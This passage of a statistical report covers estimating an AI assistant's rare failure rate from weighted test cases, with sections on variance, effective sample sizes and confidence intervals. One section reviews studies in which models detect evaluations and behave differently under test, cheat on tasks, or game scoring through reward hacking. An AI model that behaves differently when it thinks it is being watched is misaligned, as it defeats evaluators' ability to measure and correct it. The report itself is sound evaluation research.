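This estimates the failure rate in the tested part of traffic. In the running example, the estimate covers only the 99.2% of requests that fall in tested contexts, but a reader can't tell that from the resulting figure of 26.2 per 100,000. The rescaled weights add up to exactly $N$, so the sum check always passes. Methods that set the average weight to one, such as Mandoline, do this rescaling automatically.

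With such a small gap, the difference between 26 and 26.2 hardly matters. But suppose the email agent grows to 30% of traffic while the other contexts shrink in proportion. The self-normalized rate would still be 26.2, but it would describe only 70% of requests. The ordinary weighted rate would fall to 18, and the assistant would look safer only because the tests covered less of its traffic.

The company can change the target as long as it says so. Liu and colleagues review many methods that estimate a treatment's effect only among the kinds of people found in both the treated and untreated groups. They recommend choosing a main target population and treating results for other populations as supplementary. The company could likewise report 26.2 failures per 100,000 requests in tested contexts and state that these contexts cover 99.2% of traffic.

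### When the model reacts to being tested

The checks above compare what testers and users ask for, but they don't account for whether a request is part of a test. If the company recorded that as a feature of each request, no context would contain both test cases and deployment requests. "Medical advice in a test" and "medical advice in use", for example, would be separate contexts. The untested share would be 100%, and the weighted rate would be zero however often the model had failed in testing.

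The company can avoid this result by leaving the feature out, but it must then assume that, within a context, being a test doesn't affect how often the model fails. This is part of the equal-rates assumption from the start of the report. A model's reaction to testing can therefore violate either support or equal rates, depending on how the company describes its contexts, but no description eliminates the problem.

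In medical research, Campbell and Remiro-Azócar explicitly assume that taking part in a trial affects patients only through the treatment. This rules out Hawthorne effects, in which people behave differently because someone is observing them. In *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, Abdelnabi and Salem compare the Hawthorne effect to the behavior of language models, which may comply more readily with harmful requests if they detect a test and see no real consequences.

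A model can react to being evaluated only if it can detect the evaluation. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to pick out evaluation transcripts. They also used automated monitors to check the model's reasoning for signs that it was treating the conversation as an alignment evaluation or reasoning about the oversight process. The replayed conversations in the table are real conversations in which GPT-5.2 regenerated the last reply.

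| Measure | Production | Replayed conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be an evaluation when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment evaluation | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Reasoning concerns the oversight process | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The 5.38% of production transcripts that GPT-5.2 mistook for evaluations came largely from users who were informally testing the model or asking for help with school assignments. The table also shows that a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. In tests of reward hacking, where a model games the scoring instead of doing the task, GPT-5.2 identified every transcript as an evaluation when asked, but raised the possibility in its own reasoning in only 1.2% of them.

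Weighting on the classifier's verdict wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose 10 of the company's 1,000 medical tests and 94.6% of its medical traffic looked like real use. Those 10 tests would have to represent 14.2% of all traffic, so each would have a weight of about 1,400. One failure among them would add about 1,400 per 100,000 to the weighted rate. If all 10 passed, the other 990 medical tests would have almost no influence on the estimate.

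Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared behavior directly instead of measuring detection. They studied how AI agents on long tasks respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle. For each of six models, they compared the success rate in safety evaluations with that in production decisions that tested a comparable distinction. All six models did worse in the evaluations. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the evaluation was testing.

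They also found that telling the agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference to its success rate. Telling it what the evaluation was testing changed the rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct. A model's beliefs about the purpose of a test may therefore matter more than whether it knows it is being tested. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found a similar pattern in Qwen3-32B, which was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply with a request when its reasoning treated the request as a test of ability rather than a test of boundaries.

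This is evidence against equal rates, at least for agents facing this kind of decision. If the same pattern held for the company's assistant, 26 per 100,000 would be too high for the tested contexts. The cause is less certain, because the production decisions were comparable to the test cases but not identical, and the tests may have been harder. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* calls this kind of problem evaluation-deployment mismatch and notes that it can occur even when a model believes a test is real. The experiment with stated objectives shows that a model's beliefs can change its test results, but not that correcting those beliefs would close the gap with production.

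Other evidence suggests that some models behave better when they know they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) reports a small and, by the blogger's own account, very tentative experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 could cheat on a task. Adding a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. This may not contradict Hsu and Arnesen's null result, because the line revealed the benchmark and also hinted at what it was measuring. The Alignment Forum post *models may behave worse when eval aware* also describes differences between developers' models. Anthropic found less misbehavior when a Claude Opus model mentioned being in a test, and more when researchers suppressed such mentions,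 whereas Google's Gemini models sometimes misbehaved after clearly reasoning that a scenario was fictional.

The direction of the error therefore depends on the model and the test, so the company can't borrow a correction factor from another study. Developers don't always publish such a factor for their own models. cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of its audit transcripts. By cheema's reading, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. The effect could be large. If the company's assistant failed five times as often in use as in tests, the true rate in the tested contexts would be about 130 per 100,000, but the weights and their sum would not change.

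*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists several ways to reduce the problem, including suppressing a model's awareness and making tests more like deployment. Suppression is risky if different beliefs about a test push behavior in opposite directions. Making tests more like deployment restores some of the missing overlap, and replaying real conversations does this well for chat, as the 5.12% in the table shows. Replay is harder for agents because their tools respond to files and services that may have changed since the original conversation. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools' responses in coding tasks and asked another model to pick the real transcript from each pair. The second model mistook the simulated transcript for the real one 11.6% of the time at first. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, once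 the simulator had access to the original conversation, the code and other records.

Replaying conversations doesn't help with a tool that nobody has used yet. When the company launches its email agent, it has no email conversations to replay, and models most easily recognize tests as tests when they are written from scratch.

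## Measuring how unstable the weighted rate is

Even if every context has test cases, repeating the test could give a very different weighted rate. In the running example, a single medical failure accounts for 15 of the 26 failures per 100,000, and a second test of the same size could easily find no medical failures or two. Several formulas measure this instability, but those that use only the weights can give reassuring values even when the estimate depends on one or two failures.

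### The variance of a rare failure rate

Suppose the company repeats its test with the same number of cases in each context. If the cases fail independently, the number of failures $f_i$ in context $i$ follows a binomial distribution with variance $n_i r_i(1-r_i)$. When failures are rare, $1-r_i$ is almost 1, so the variance is about $n_i r_i$, the expected number of failures. The weighted rate multiplies $f_i$ by $w_i/N$, which multiplies the variance by the square of that:

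$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i w_i^2\, n_i r_i(1-r_i) \approx \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i w_i^2\, n_i r_i .$$

The company doesn't know $r_i$, but it can replace the expected number of failures by the number it observed:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\hat R) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i w_i^2 f_i = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{j\ \text{failed}} w_j^2 .$$

In the running example, the squared weights of the failed cases add up to 225 for medical advice, 18 for general chat, 3.2 for coding and 0.02 for hostile requests, or 246.2 in total. The square root is 15.7, so the standard error is 15.7 per 100,000 on a rate of 26. The medical failure accounts for 58% of the estimate and 91% of its variance. The fifty hostile failures together account for less than 0.01% of the variance.

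If testers draw the cases at random from one pool, the number of cases in each context varies too. *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2018) gives the variance for that design. The estimate of this variance is the same sum minus $\hat R^2/N$, which lowers it by less than 0.003% in the example.

The formula treats the weights as exact. If the company estimated its traffic shares from 1,000 labeled requests, the error in those shares would raise the standard error only from 15.69 to about 15.73. The formula also treats failures as independent, which they may not be if testers run the same prompt several times. In that case, the company should add up each prompt's failure weights before squaring. If both chat failures came from one prompt, they would contribute $6^2 = 36$ instead of 18, and the standard error would be 16.3.

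### The effective number of failures

Dividing the standard error by the weighted rate gives the relative error, and $N$ cancels:

$$\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{j\ \text{failed}} w_j^2}}{\sum_{j\ \text{failed}} w_j} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{F_{\text{eff}}}}, \qquad F_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_{j\ \text{failed}} w_j\big)^2}{\sum_{j\ \text{failed}} w_j^2} .$$

$F_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of failures. It equals the actual number if all the failed cases have the same weight, and it approaches 1 if one of them outweighs the rest. For random traffic, the relative error is about one divided by the square root of the expected number of failures, so a random sample of traffic with $F_{\text{eff}}$ failures would give the same precision as the weighted rate.

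In the example, $F_{\text{eff}}$ is $26^2/246.2$, or 2.7. The company found 58 failures, but its estimate has a relative error of 60%, which is only as precise as an estimate based on about three failures in random traffic.

*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) proposes a general version of this formula that multiplies each case's weight by the size of its outcome. When the outcome is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, the general formula reduces to $F_{\text{eff}}$.

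### Kish's effective sample size

A much more common measure counts all the test cases instead of the failures. The survey statistician Leslie Kish introduced it in the 1960s, and it is easy to derive. Let $Y_j$ be the outcome of test case $j$, and assume that the outcomes are independent and all have the same variance $\sigma^2$, whatever their weights. Then the variance of their weighted average is

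$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{\sum_j w_j Y_j}{\sum_j w_j}\right) = \sigma^2\,\frac{\sum_j w_j^2}{\big(\sum_j w_j\big)^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{N_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_j w_j\big)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2} .$$

A plain average of $N_{\text{eff}}$ cases would have the same variance. In the example, the weights of all 100,000 cases add up to 99,200 and their squares add up to 423,580, so $N_{\text{eff}}$ is about 23,200.

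An effective sample size of 23,200 out of 100,000 cases does not guarantee a precise estimate of a rare failure rate. At a rate of 26 per 100,000, 23,200 random requests would contain only about six failures. The effective sample size compares a weighted test with random sampling, which is itself imprecise when failures are rare. Elvira and colleagues give an example where the test distribution matches the target exactly. All the weights are 1, so the effective sample size equals the number of cases, yet the relative error grows without limit as the event becomes rarer.

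The remaining gap between six failures and 2.7 comes from the assumption of equal variances in Kish's formula. A pass-or-fail outcome with a small failure rate $r_i$ has a variance of about $r_i$, so equal variances would mean that the model fails equally often in every context. If it did, the raw rate would already be correct. Owen points out the same weakness, noting that the derivation treats the weights as fixed although the outcomes are linked to them.

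In deployment, the average request in the tested contexts has a weight of 4.3, but the average failure has a weight of 9.5, because more than half of the failures involve medical advice. Kish's formula therefore overstates the effective sample size for the failure rate by a factor of about 2.2, the ratio of the two weights. The correct size is about 10,500 random requests, which would contain 2.7 failures on average.

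Agarwal, Vats and Elvira (2021), in *A principled stopping rule for importance sampling*, define an effective sample size that depends on the outcome, and it gives this figure of 10,500. They recommend sampling until it passes a threshold, which for a single outcome and 95% confidence is $15.4/\varepsilon^2$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable width of the confidence interval, as a fraction of the outcome's standard deviation across traffic. With $\varepsilon$ at 5%, the threshold is about 6,100 and the company's test passes easily, even though the interval would be more than twice as wide as the failure rate. A rare outcome's standard deviation is far larger than its average, so an interval can be narrow relative to the standard deviation and still wide relative to the rate. If the company measures the width against the rate instead, the same threshold applies to the effective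 number of failures, and an interval no wider than the rate would take about 15 effective failures.

Kish's formula can also be far too pessimistic. Owen describes a simulation of a software project with ten tasks of random length, used to estimate the probability that the project takes more than 70 days. Making every task four times longer on average gave an effective sample size of 4.9 from 10,000 runs, with one run holding 43% of the weight. Lengthening only the four tasks on the critical path worked much better. With 200,000 runs, the estimate was 3.2 per 100,000, with a standard error of about 1% of that. Kish's formula gave an effective sample size of only 7,470, yet the variance was about 1,200 times lower than random sampling would have given, because the simulation produced many late projects and these had small weights.

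Elvira and colleagues trace the problems with Kish's formula to the approximations used to derive it. They start from a definition: $N$ times the variance under random sampling from the target, divided by the variance of the self-normalized estimate. Getting from this definition to Kish's formula requires ignoring the bias of the self-normalized estimate, approximating its variance twice by a Taylor expansion, and replacing averages over the test distribution with averages over the sample. The second expansion drops a term that measures whether high-weight cases also have more variable outcomes. For rare failures, this term accounts for the factor of 2.2. The formula's value always lies between 1 and $N$, so it can't reflect an estimate that has infinite variance or one that has lower variance than random sampling, as in Owen's simulation.

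### When an important failure does not occur

Standard errors and effective numbers of failures are more relevant than Kish's formula, but they depend on which failures happen to occur. If the true failure rates are those in the running example's table, including 1 in 1,000 for medical advice, then the true weighted rate is 26 per 100,000, excluding the email agent. The chance that all 1,000 medical tests pass is then $0.999^{1000}$, or 37%.

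The next table shows what the company would report for different numbers of medical failures if failures in the other contexts stayed the same.

| Medical failures | Probability | Weighted rate, per 100,000 | Reported standard error | Distance from the true rate, in reported standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 11 | 4.6 | −3.3 |
| 1 | 37% | 26 | 15.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 18% | 41 | 21.7 | +0.7 |
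| 3 | 6% | 56 | 26.4 | +1.1 |

In more than a third of repetitions, the company would report a rate less than half the true one, with a standard error less than a third of the true one. The true rate would lie more than three standard errors above the estimate, which would almost never happen if the errors were normally distributed. The effective number of failures would be 5.7, about twice as high as when the company does see a medical failure, so the estimate would look more precise even though it is more misleading.

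The problem gets worse when the heavily weighted context has fewer tests. If the company had replaced 900 of the medical tests with hostile ones, the remaining 100 would have a weight of 150 each, and there would be a 90% chance that all 100 pass. So the company would usually report about 11 per 100,000 with a standard error of 4.6, as before. Kish's effective sample size, which doesn't depend on how many tests happen to fail, would drop from 23,200 to about 4,000.

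The link between the estimate and its standard error also makes it risky to combine several rounds of testing. A standard method weights each round in inverse proportion to its estimated variance. Suppose one round has no medical failures and gives a rate of 11, and a second has one and gives 26. Because the first round seems much more precise, the method would give a combined rate of 12.2, while a plain average would give 18.5. Owen warns against using estimated variances this way because they are typically correlated with the estimates.

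Chatterjee and Diaconis object more generally to judging an estimate by its observed variance. They consider a tester who keeps adding samples until the estimated variance falls below some tolerance. They prove that the tester will very probably stop by a sample size that depends only on the tolerance, however different the test and target distributions are. This stopping rule can't be a valid test of accuracy, because some pairs of distributions need far more samples than others for an accurate estimate. Their limit on the stopping point is about $10^{303}$ samples for a tolerance of 0.1, so the theorem itself matters little in practice.

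Their numerical example is more persuasive. It samples sets of 100 fair coin flips, reweights them to represent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, and estimates the average weight, which is known to be 1. As the sample grew from one set to a million, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small even while the actual error was large. The sets that contribute most to the true average had not come up yet, so neither the estimate nor its apparent variance included them. A small observed variance is therefore necessary but not sufficient for an accurate estimate.

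### How many test cases theory requires

Chatterjee and Diaconis also calculate how large a sample has to be. Their answer uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the weight over deployment traffic:

$$D = \sum_i p_i \ln w_i .$$

Under fairly general conditions, an accurate estimate takes roughly $e^D$ test cases. This makes sense because a typical deployment request has a weight of around $e^D$, so requests like it are about $e^D$ times rarer in the tests than in traffic. With far fewer than $e^D$ cases, the tests would probably include no such requests.

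In the running example, $D$ is infinite because the email agent's weight would be infinite. For the tested 99.2% of traffic, $D$ is about 0.99 and $e^D$ is about 3. Three test cases can't measure a rate of 26 per 100,000, but the theorem requires only a small absolute error, and for such a rare failure even an estimate of zero has one.

Chatterjee and Diaconis therefore prove a separate theorem for rare events, which requires the estimate to be close to the truth in relative terms. It replaces deployment traffic with only the part of it that fails. If context $i$ accounts for a share $s_i$ of all failures in deployment, the relevant divergence is

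$$D_{\text{fail}} = \sum_i s_i \ln\frac{w_i}{R} .$$

At the observed rates, medical advice accounts for 15/26 of the failures, and $e^{D_{\text{fail}}}$ is about 20,000. The company ran five times as many tests and still has a relative error of 60%, so passing this threshold does not guarantee precision. Chatterjee and Diaconis say they did not try to find the best error limits. Owen calculates that one of their theorems guarantees success with 95% confidence only for samples more than $6.55\times10^{12}$ times larger than $e^D$. $D_{\text{fail}}$ also depends on the true failure rates. If the medical reply had passed, the company would have estimated the threshold at about 11,000 instead of 20,000.

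Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, use the chi-squared divergence instead. If the weights average one over the tests, this is their average squared value minus one:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j w_j^2 - 1 .$$

Sanz-Alonso and Wang show that the sample must be large compared with $1+\chi^2$ to guarantee accuracy for every outcome of limited size, and that Kish's effective sample size is approximately $N/(1+\chi^2)$. In the example, $\chi^2$ is 3.3 after rescaling the weights to average one, and dividing 100,000 by 4.3 gives 23,200 again. They also show that, for outcomes between −1 and 1, the mean squared error of the self-normalized rate is at most $4(1+\chi^2)/N$. For the company, this means a typical error of up to 1,300 per 100,000, fifty times the weighted rate. The limit has to hold for the worst possible outcome, so it is much too loose for a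 rare one. They do not address how to sample for one particular outcome, which they describe as central to simulating rare events.

The two divergences can give very different results. With 40 independent features that each shift by half a standard deviation, as in the earlier calculation, $1+\chi^2$ is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, while $e^D$ is $e^5$, or about 150. The chi-squared divergence squares the weights, so it depends much more on a few very large ones. Chatterjee and Diaconis argue that sample sizes based on variance are often unnecessarily large for this reason.

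They also suggest dividing the largest weight by the sum of all the weights, averaging this ratio over repeated samples, and accepting a sample if the average is below a threshold such as 0.01. In the example the ratio is 15/99,200, or about 0.00015, so the company would pass by a wide margin. This diagnostic doesn't depend on which cases failed.

It can also miss a context altogether, as Chatterjee and Diaconis show with an example. In a testing version of that example, half of traffic falls in a context that supplies one in a million cases in the test pool. A random set of 1,000 tests would almost certainly include no cases from that context. The tests would each have a weight of about 1/2, and the largest weight would be only 0.1% of the total. The sum of the weights would reveal the problem, because it would be about half the number of tests.

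### The tail of the weights

When a classifier gives every request its own weight, the sample may contain a few very large weights, and the true distribution may contain even larger ones. In *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015) estimate how heavy the tail of the weight distribution is by fitting a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest weights in the sample. The weights have finite variance if the fitted distribution's shape parameter $k$ is below 1/2, and a finite mean if $k$ is below 1.

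| Estimated $k$ | What Vehtari and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Very stable estimates with any of the methods they compared |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | Finite variance, but the error of plain weighting grows considerably near 1/2 |
| 1/2 to 0.7 | Infinite variance, though estimates are still usable after smoothing the largest weights |
| 0.7 to 1 | Impractically slow improvement with more data, and unreliable error estimates |
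| 1 or more | No finite mean, and possibly large bias at practical sample sizes |

The limit of 0.7 applies to large samples. *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (2026) uses a stricter limit for small samples, $1 - 1/\log_{10} S$, where $S$ is the number of weights. This limit is 0.5 for 100 weights and reaches 0.7 at about 2,200.

More data helps less as $k$ rises. Halving the error normally takes four times as much data. According to Vehtari, in *Pareto-k̂ as practical pre-asymptotic diagnostic of Monte Carlo estimates*, it takes ten times as much when $k$ is around 0.7, and no amount is enough when $k$ exceeds 1. Vehtari adds that the diagnostic is useful even for weights that have an upper limit, and therefore a finite variance, because the limit may be so high that no practical sample comes near it. Until a sample does, the weights behave as if they had no limit.

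The diagnostic is poorly suited to weights from a table of contexts. For 100,000 cases, Vehtari and colleagues' rule uses the 949 largest weights. In the running example, the 1,000 medical tests each have a weight of 15, so the 949 largest weights are all equal and there is no tail to fit.

Vehtari and colleagues recommend a second check that multiplies each weight by the outcome $h$, or by $\sqrt{1+h^2}$ if $h$ can be zero. For pass-or-fail outcomes, this multiplies the weights of the failed cases by 1.41 and leaves the others unchanged. With 58 failures among 100,000 cases, this check will usually give almost the same result as checking the weights alone. Restricting the fit to the 58 failures wouldn't help much, because the rule would use only about 11 of them. The method also pulls the estimate toward 0.5 as strongly as ten extra observations would, so that pull would determine nearly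 half of the result.

### Weights alone or weights and failures

The next table compares the measures for the company's actual results and for the same results without the medical failure.

| Measure | Uses failures? | Actual results | If the medical reply had passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kish's effective sample size | No | 23,200 | 23,200 |
| Chi-squared divergence | No | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Required sample, $e^D$ | No | 3 | 3 |
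| Largest weight as a share of all weights | No | 0.015% | 0.015% |
| Pareto $k$ | No, or barely | No tail to fit | No tail to fit |
| Required sample for rare failures, $e^{D_{\text{fail}}}$ | Yes | 20,000 | 11,000 |
| Effective sample size for the failure rate | Yes | 10,500 | 51,400 |
| Standard error, per 100,000 | Yes | 15.7 | 4.6 |
| Effective number of failures | Yes | 2.7 | 5.7 |

The measures that use only weights are the same in both columns, so they can't show that a single failure makes up most of the estimate. Every measure that uses failures looks better in the last column, where the estimate is further from the truth. The company needs both kinds of measure, but neither kind accounts for the email agent.

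### What to report

The company should report the largest weight and the number of tests given that weight, along with the weighted rate. In the example, this is a weight of 15 on 1,000 medical tests, which represent 15% of traffic. Readers can then see how thinly the tests cover an important context, whether or not any of them failed.

It should also report how much of the estimate comes from the top few failures. The medical failure contributes 58%, and the two chat failures bring the total to 81%. Three cases are few enough for someone to read them all and check that the grader and the labeler were right. The effective number of failures, 2.7, should appear next to the raw count of 58, because a reader who sees only the raw count will assume a relative error of about 13% instead of 60%.

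The last item is how much the weighted rate changes when one failure is added or removed, which is $w_i/N$ for a failure in context $i$.

| Context | Weighted rate with one failure fewer | Weighted rate with one failure more |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 11 | 41 |
| General chat | 23 | 29 |
| Coding help | 25.2 | 26.8 |
| Hostile requests | 25.98 | 26.02 |

Removing a failure is informative only if the important failure occurred, but adding one is informative even if it didn't, because the size of the change depends only on the weight. In the 37% of repetitions without a medical failure, the company would report 11 per 100,000 with a standard error of 4.6, and the observed failures would not suggest a problem. If the company also had to state that one failure among the 1,000 medical tests would have raised the rate to 26, readers would know not to trust that standard error.

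## Setting a confidence interval with few failures or none

The company has a weighted rate of 26 per 100,000 with a standard error of 15.7, and it needs a range that probably contains the true rate. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a procedure that should capture the true rate in at least 95% of repeated tests. The share of tests in which the procedure actually does so is its coverage. With only a few effective failures, the usual procedures have coverage well below 95%, mainly because their upper limits are too low. Until the discussion returns to the email agent, "the true rate" means the rate in the tested contexts.

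### Why the usual intervals fail

The most common interval assumes that the estimate follows a normal distribution and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. For the company, this gives 26 ± 30.8, or −4.8 to 56.8 per 100,000. A failure rate can't be negative, but the company could replace the lower limit with zero. The more serious problem is that the upper limit can be too low. If the true failure rates are those in the running example's table, the true rate is 26 per 100,000, but the upper limit is typically only about 20 when no medical test fails. Under the same failure rates, the normal interval contains the true rate in only about 70% of repetitions.

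In small unweighted tests, normal intervals are well known to contain the true rate less often than they should. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of language models whose true accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100%. With 100 questions, 95% normal intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Coverage can fall further when the true rate is near zero. Bayer, Fay and Graubard (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for Prevalence Estimates from Complex Surveys with Imperfect Assays*, cite survey simulations in which coverage fell below 85% for conditions affecting less than 2% of people.

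The bootstrap avoids the normal assumption by drawing many new samples from the test cases, with replacement, and recalculating the rate for each. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. For the company's actual results, resampling within each context gives about 5 to 62 per 100,000, which stays above zero. But the bootstrap can only redraw failures that occurred. If all 1,000 medical tests had passed, every resample would also contain zero medical failures, and the upper limit would be about 21 per 100,000. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, bootstrap intervals also had too little coverage in small samples.

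The output weights described earlier have the same problem. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), which reweights failures from a model altered to fail more often, warns that any batch of practical size can miss failures that the altered model rarely produces. A bootstrap of that batch would miss them too.

### The gamma interval

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they compare death rates between populations of different ages. They weight each age group's death rate by that group's share of a standard population, and a single death in a small group can change the result considerably. Fay and Feuer (1997), in *Confidence Intervals for Directly Standardized Rates*, proposed an interval that allows for one more death in the group where a single death has the most weight.

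Their method starts from the exact interval for an unweighted count. A count $X$ of rare, independent events follows a Poisson distribution with some mean $\mu$. Its probabilities are linked to the gamma distribution, a skewed distribution on the positive numbers:

$$\Pr(X \ge x \mid \mu) = \Pr(Z \le \mu) ,$$

where $Z$ follows a gamma distribution whose mean and variance are both $x$. The lower limit of a 95% interval is the value of $\mu$ at which a count of $x$ or more would have a probability of 2.5%. By the formula, this is the 2.5th percentile of $Z$. The upper limit is the value at which a count of $x$ or fewer would have a probability of 2.5%, so that a count of $x+1$ or more would have a probability of 97.5%. It is therefore the 97.5th percentile of a gamma distribution whose mean and variance are both $x+1$.

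Fay and Feuer assume that a similar link holds approximately for a weighted rate. For the lower limit, they use a gamma distribution whose mean is the weighted rate $\hat R$ and whose variance is its estimated variance $\hat V$. The upper limit needs a counterpart to $x+1$, but an extra failure could occur in any context and so have any of the weights. They assume the worst case, in which it has the largest weight of all. It then adds $k = w_{\max}/N$ to the rate and $k^2$ to the variance:

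| Limit | Mean of the gamma distribution | Variance | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | $\hat R$ | $\hat V$ | 2.5th |
| Upper | $\hat R + k$ | $\hat V + k^2$ | 97.5th |

Statistical software usually takes a shape (the squared mean divided by the variance) and a scale (the variance divided by the mean).

In the running example, the lower distribution has a mean of 26 and a variance of 246.2. Its scale is therefore 9.47, and its shape is 2.75, which equals the effective number of failures. Its 2.5th percentile is 4.8 per 100,000. For the upper limit, the company adds one imaginary medical failure with a weight of 15, which raises the mean to 41 and the variance to 471.2. The shape is then 3.57 and the scale is 11.49, so the 97.5th percentile is 93.2 per 100,000. The interval runs from about 5 to 93 per 100,000, so the company's data are compatible with rates that differ by a factor of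 19.

The imaginary failure matters most when no real medical failure occurs. In that case, the company would calculate an interval of 3.9 to 65 around its estimate of 11, and the interval would contain the true rate of 26.

Fay and Feuer found an extreme case of this in Michigan birth records from 1950 to 1964. They looked at the rate of Down syndrome among children who were at least their mother's fifth, adjusted to the age distribution of all mothers. There were 740 cases, which would normally be plenty. But mothers under 20 accounted for 11% of all births and only 327 of the fifth or later births, none with Down syndrome. One case among those 327 would have raised the adjusted rate from 75.5 to 110.2 per 100,000. An interval based on an approximation to the bootstrap ran from 68.4 to 84.6, while the gamma interval ran from 67.7 to 188.3.

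They then simulated 10,000 repetitions, assuming that these youngest mothers had the same risk as all mothers under 20. The upper limit of the bootstrap-type interval was below the true rate in 16% of the repetitions, although this should happen in at most 2.5%. The upper limit of the gamma interval was never below the true rate, so the gamma interval was much more cautious than it needed to be.

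### Putting an effective sample size into a binomial interval

Survey statisticians often use a different approach. Graubard and Korn (1998), in *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts*, modified the exact interval for an unweighted proportion so that it could handle weighted surveys. Bayer and colleagues describe a version of this Korn–Graubard interval that first calculates an effective sample size from the estimated rate and variance:

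$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\hat R\,(1-\hat R)}{\hat V} .$$

It then calculates the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval as if $n_{\text{eff}}\hat R$ failures had occurred in $n_{\text{eff}}$ random requests. Neither number has to be whole. In the running example, 2.7 failures in about 10,600 requests give an interval of 4.8 to 79 failures per 100,000.

The lower limit matches the gamma interval's, but the upper limits differ because the methods give different weights to one imaginary extra failure. For rare failures, the binomial formula amounts to giving it a weight of $N\hat V/\hat R$, the average weight of the failures that occurred, with heavier ones counting for more. That average is 9.5 here, while Fay and Feuer use 15. If the medical reply had passed, the average would drop to 1.9, because all the remaining failures have small weights. The upper limit would then be 24.4, just below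 the true rate.

The next table compares the three intervals. The last column shows how often each interval would contain the true rate if the company repeated its test, assuming the failure rates from the running example.

| Interval | Actual results, per 100,000 | If the medical reply had passed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | −4.8 to 56.8 | 2.0 to 20.0 | 70% |
| Korn–Graubard | 4.8 to 79 | 3.9 to 24.4 | 76% |
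| Gamma | 4.8 to 93 | 3.9 to 65 | 99% |

Bayer and colleagues found the same pattern in published simulations that compared the gamma interval with Korn–Graubard and another survey method, using 10,000 datasets for each scenario. They varied how unequal the weights were, measured by the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average). Coverage of the other two methods fell below 60% when the coefficient exceeded 4 and only 0.5% of people had the condition, most of them in heavily weighted groups. The gamma interval's coverage was at least 95% in every scenario, but with very unequal weights it was often two or three times as wide as the other intervals. The coefficient for the company's test cases is 1.8.

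*Evaluation of four gamma-based methods for calculating confidence intervals* simulated death rates for 3,147 US counties. One of the methods it tested, the Anderson–Rosenberg interval, has nearly the same upper limit as Korn–Graubard when events are rare. For rare causes of death in small ethnic groups, where the weights varied a lot and there were 10 to 99 deaths, this interval reached 95% coverage in only about three-quarters of counties. Only the original Fay–Feuer interval maintained its coverage in every case, and the paper recommends it when the spread of the weights is unknown. Nobody has proved that it always reaches its stated coverage, although every simulation so far supports this.

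Much of the trouble with the Korn–Graubard interval comes from having to estimate the effective sample size. *Comparative Study of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys* (Franco, Little and colleagues, 2018) compared eight intervals and concluded that this estimation was the main reason otherwise good methods had too little coverage.

A narrower interval can still be reasonable when there are more events. Bayer and colleagues reanalyzed a survey of 8,058 American adults that looked for undiagnosed coronavirus infections. A Korn–Graubard-type interval ran from 2.5% to 6.7%, and a gamma-type interval from 2.6% to 7.5%. They judged that the narrower interval might be better there. For the 1,281 Hispanic participants, the upper limits were much further apart, at 11.8% and 20.0%.

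With so few effective failures, the company should report the gamma interval. Giving the imaginary failure a smaller weight would narrow the interval, but when Fay and Feuer tried the average weight of the observed failures, coverage became too low as the weights grew more unequal.

### When no test fails

Suppose all 100,000 of the company's tests had passed. The weighted failure rate and its estimated variance would both be zero, whatever the weights. The normal interval would therefore run from zero to zero, and so would the bootstrap interval, because every resample would contain only passes.

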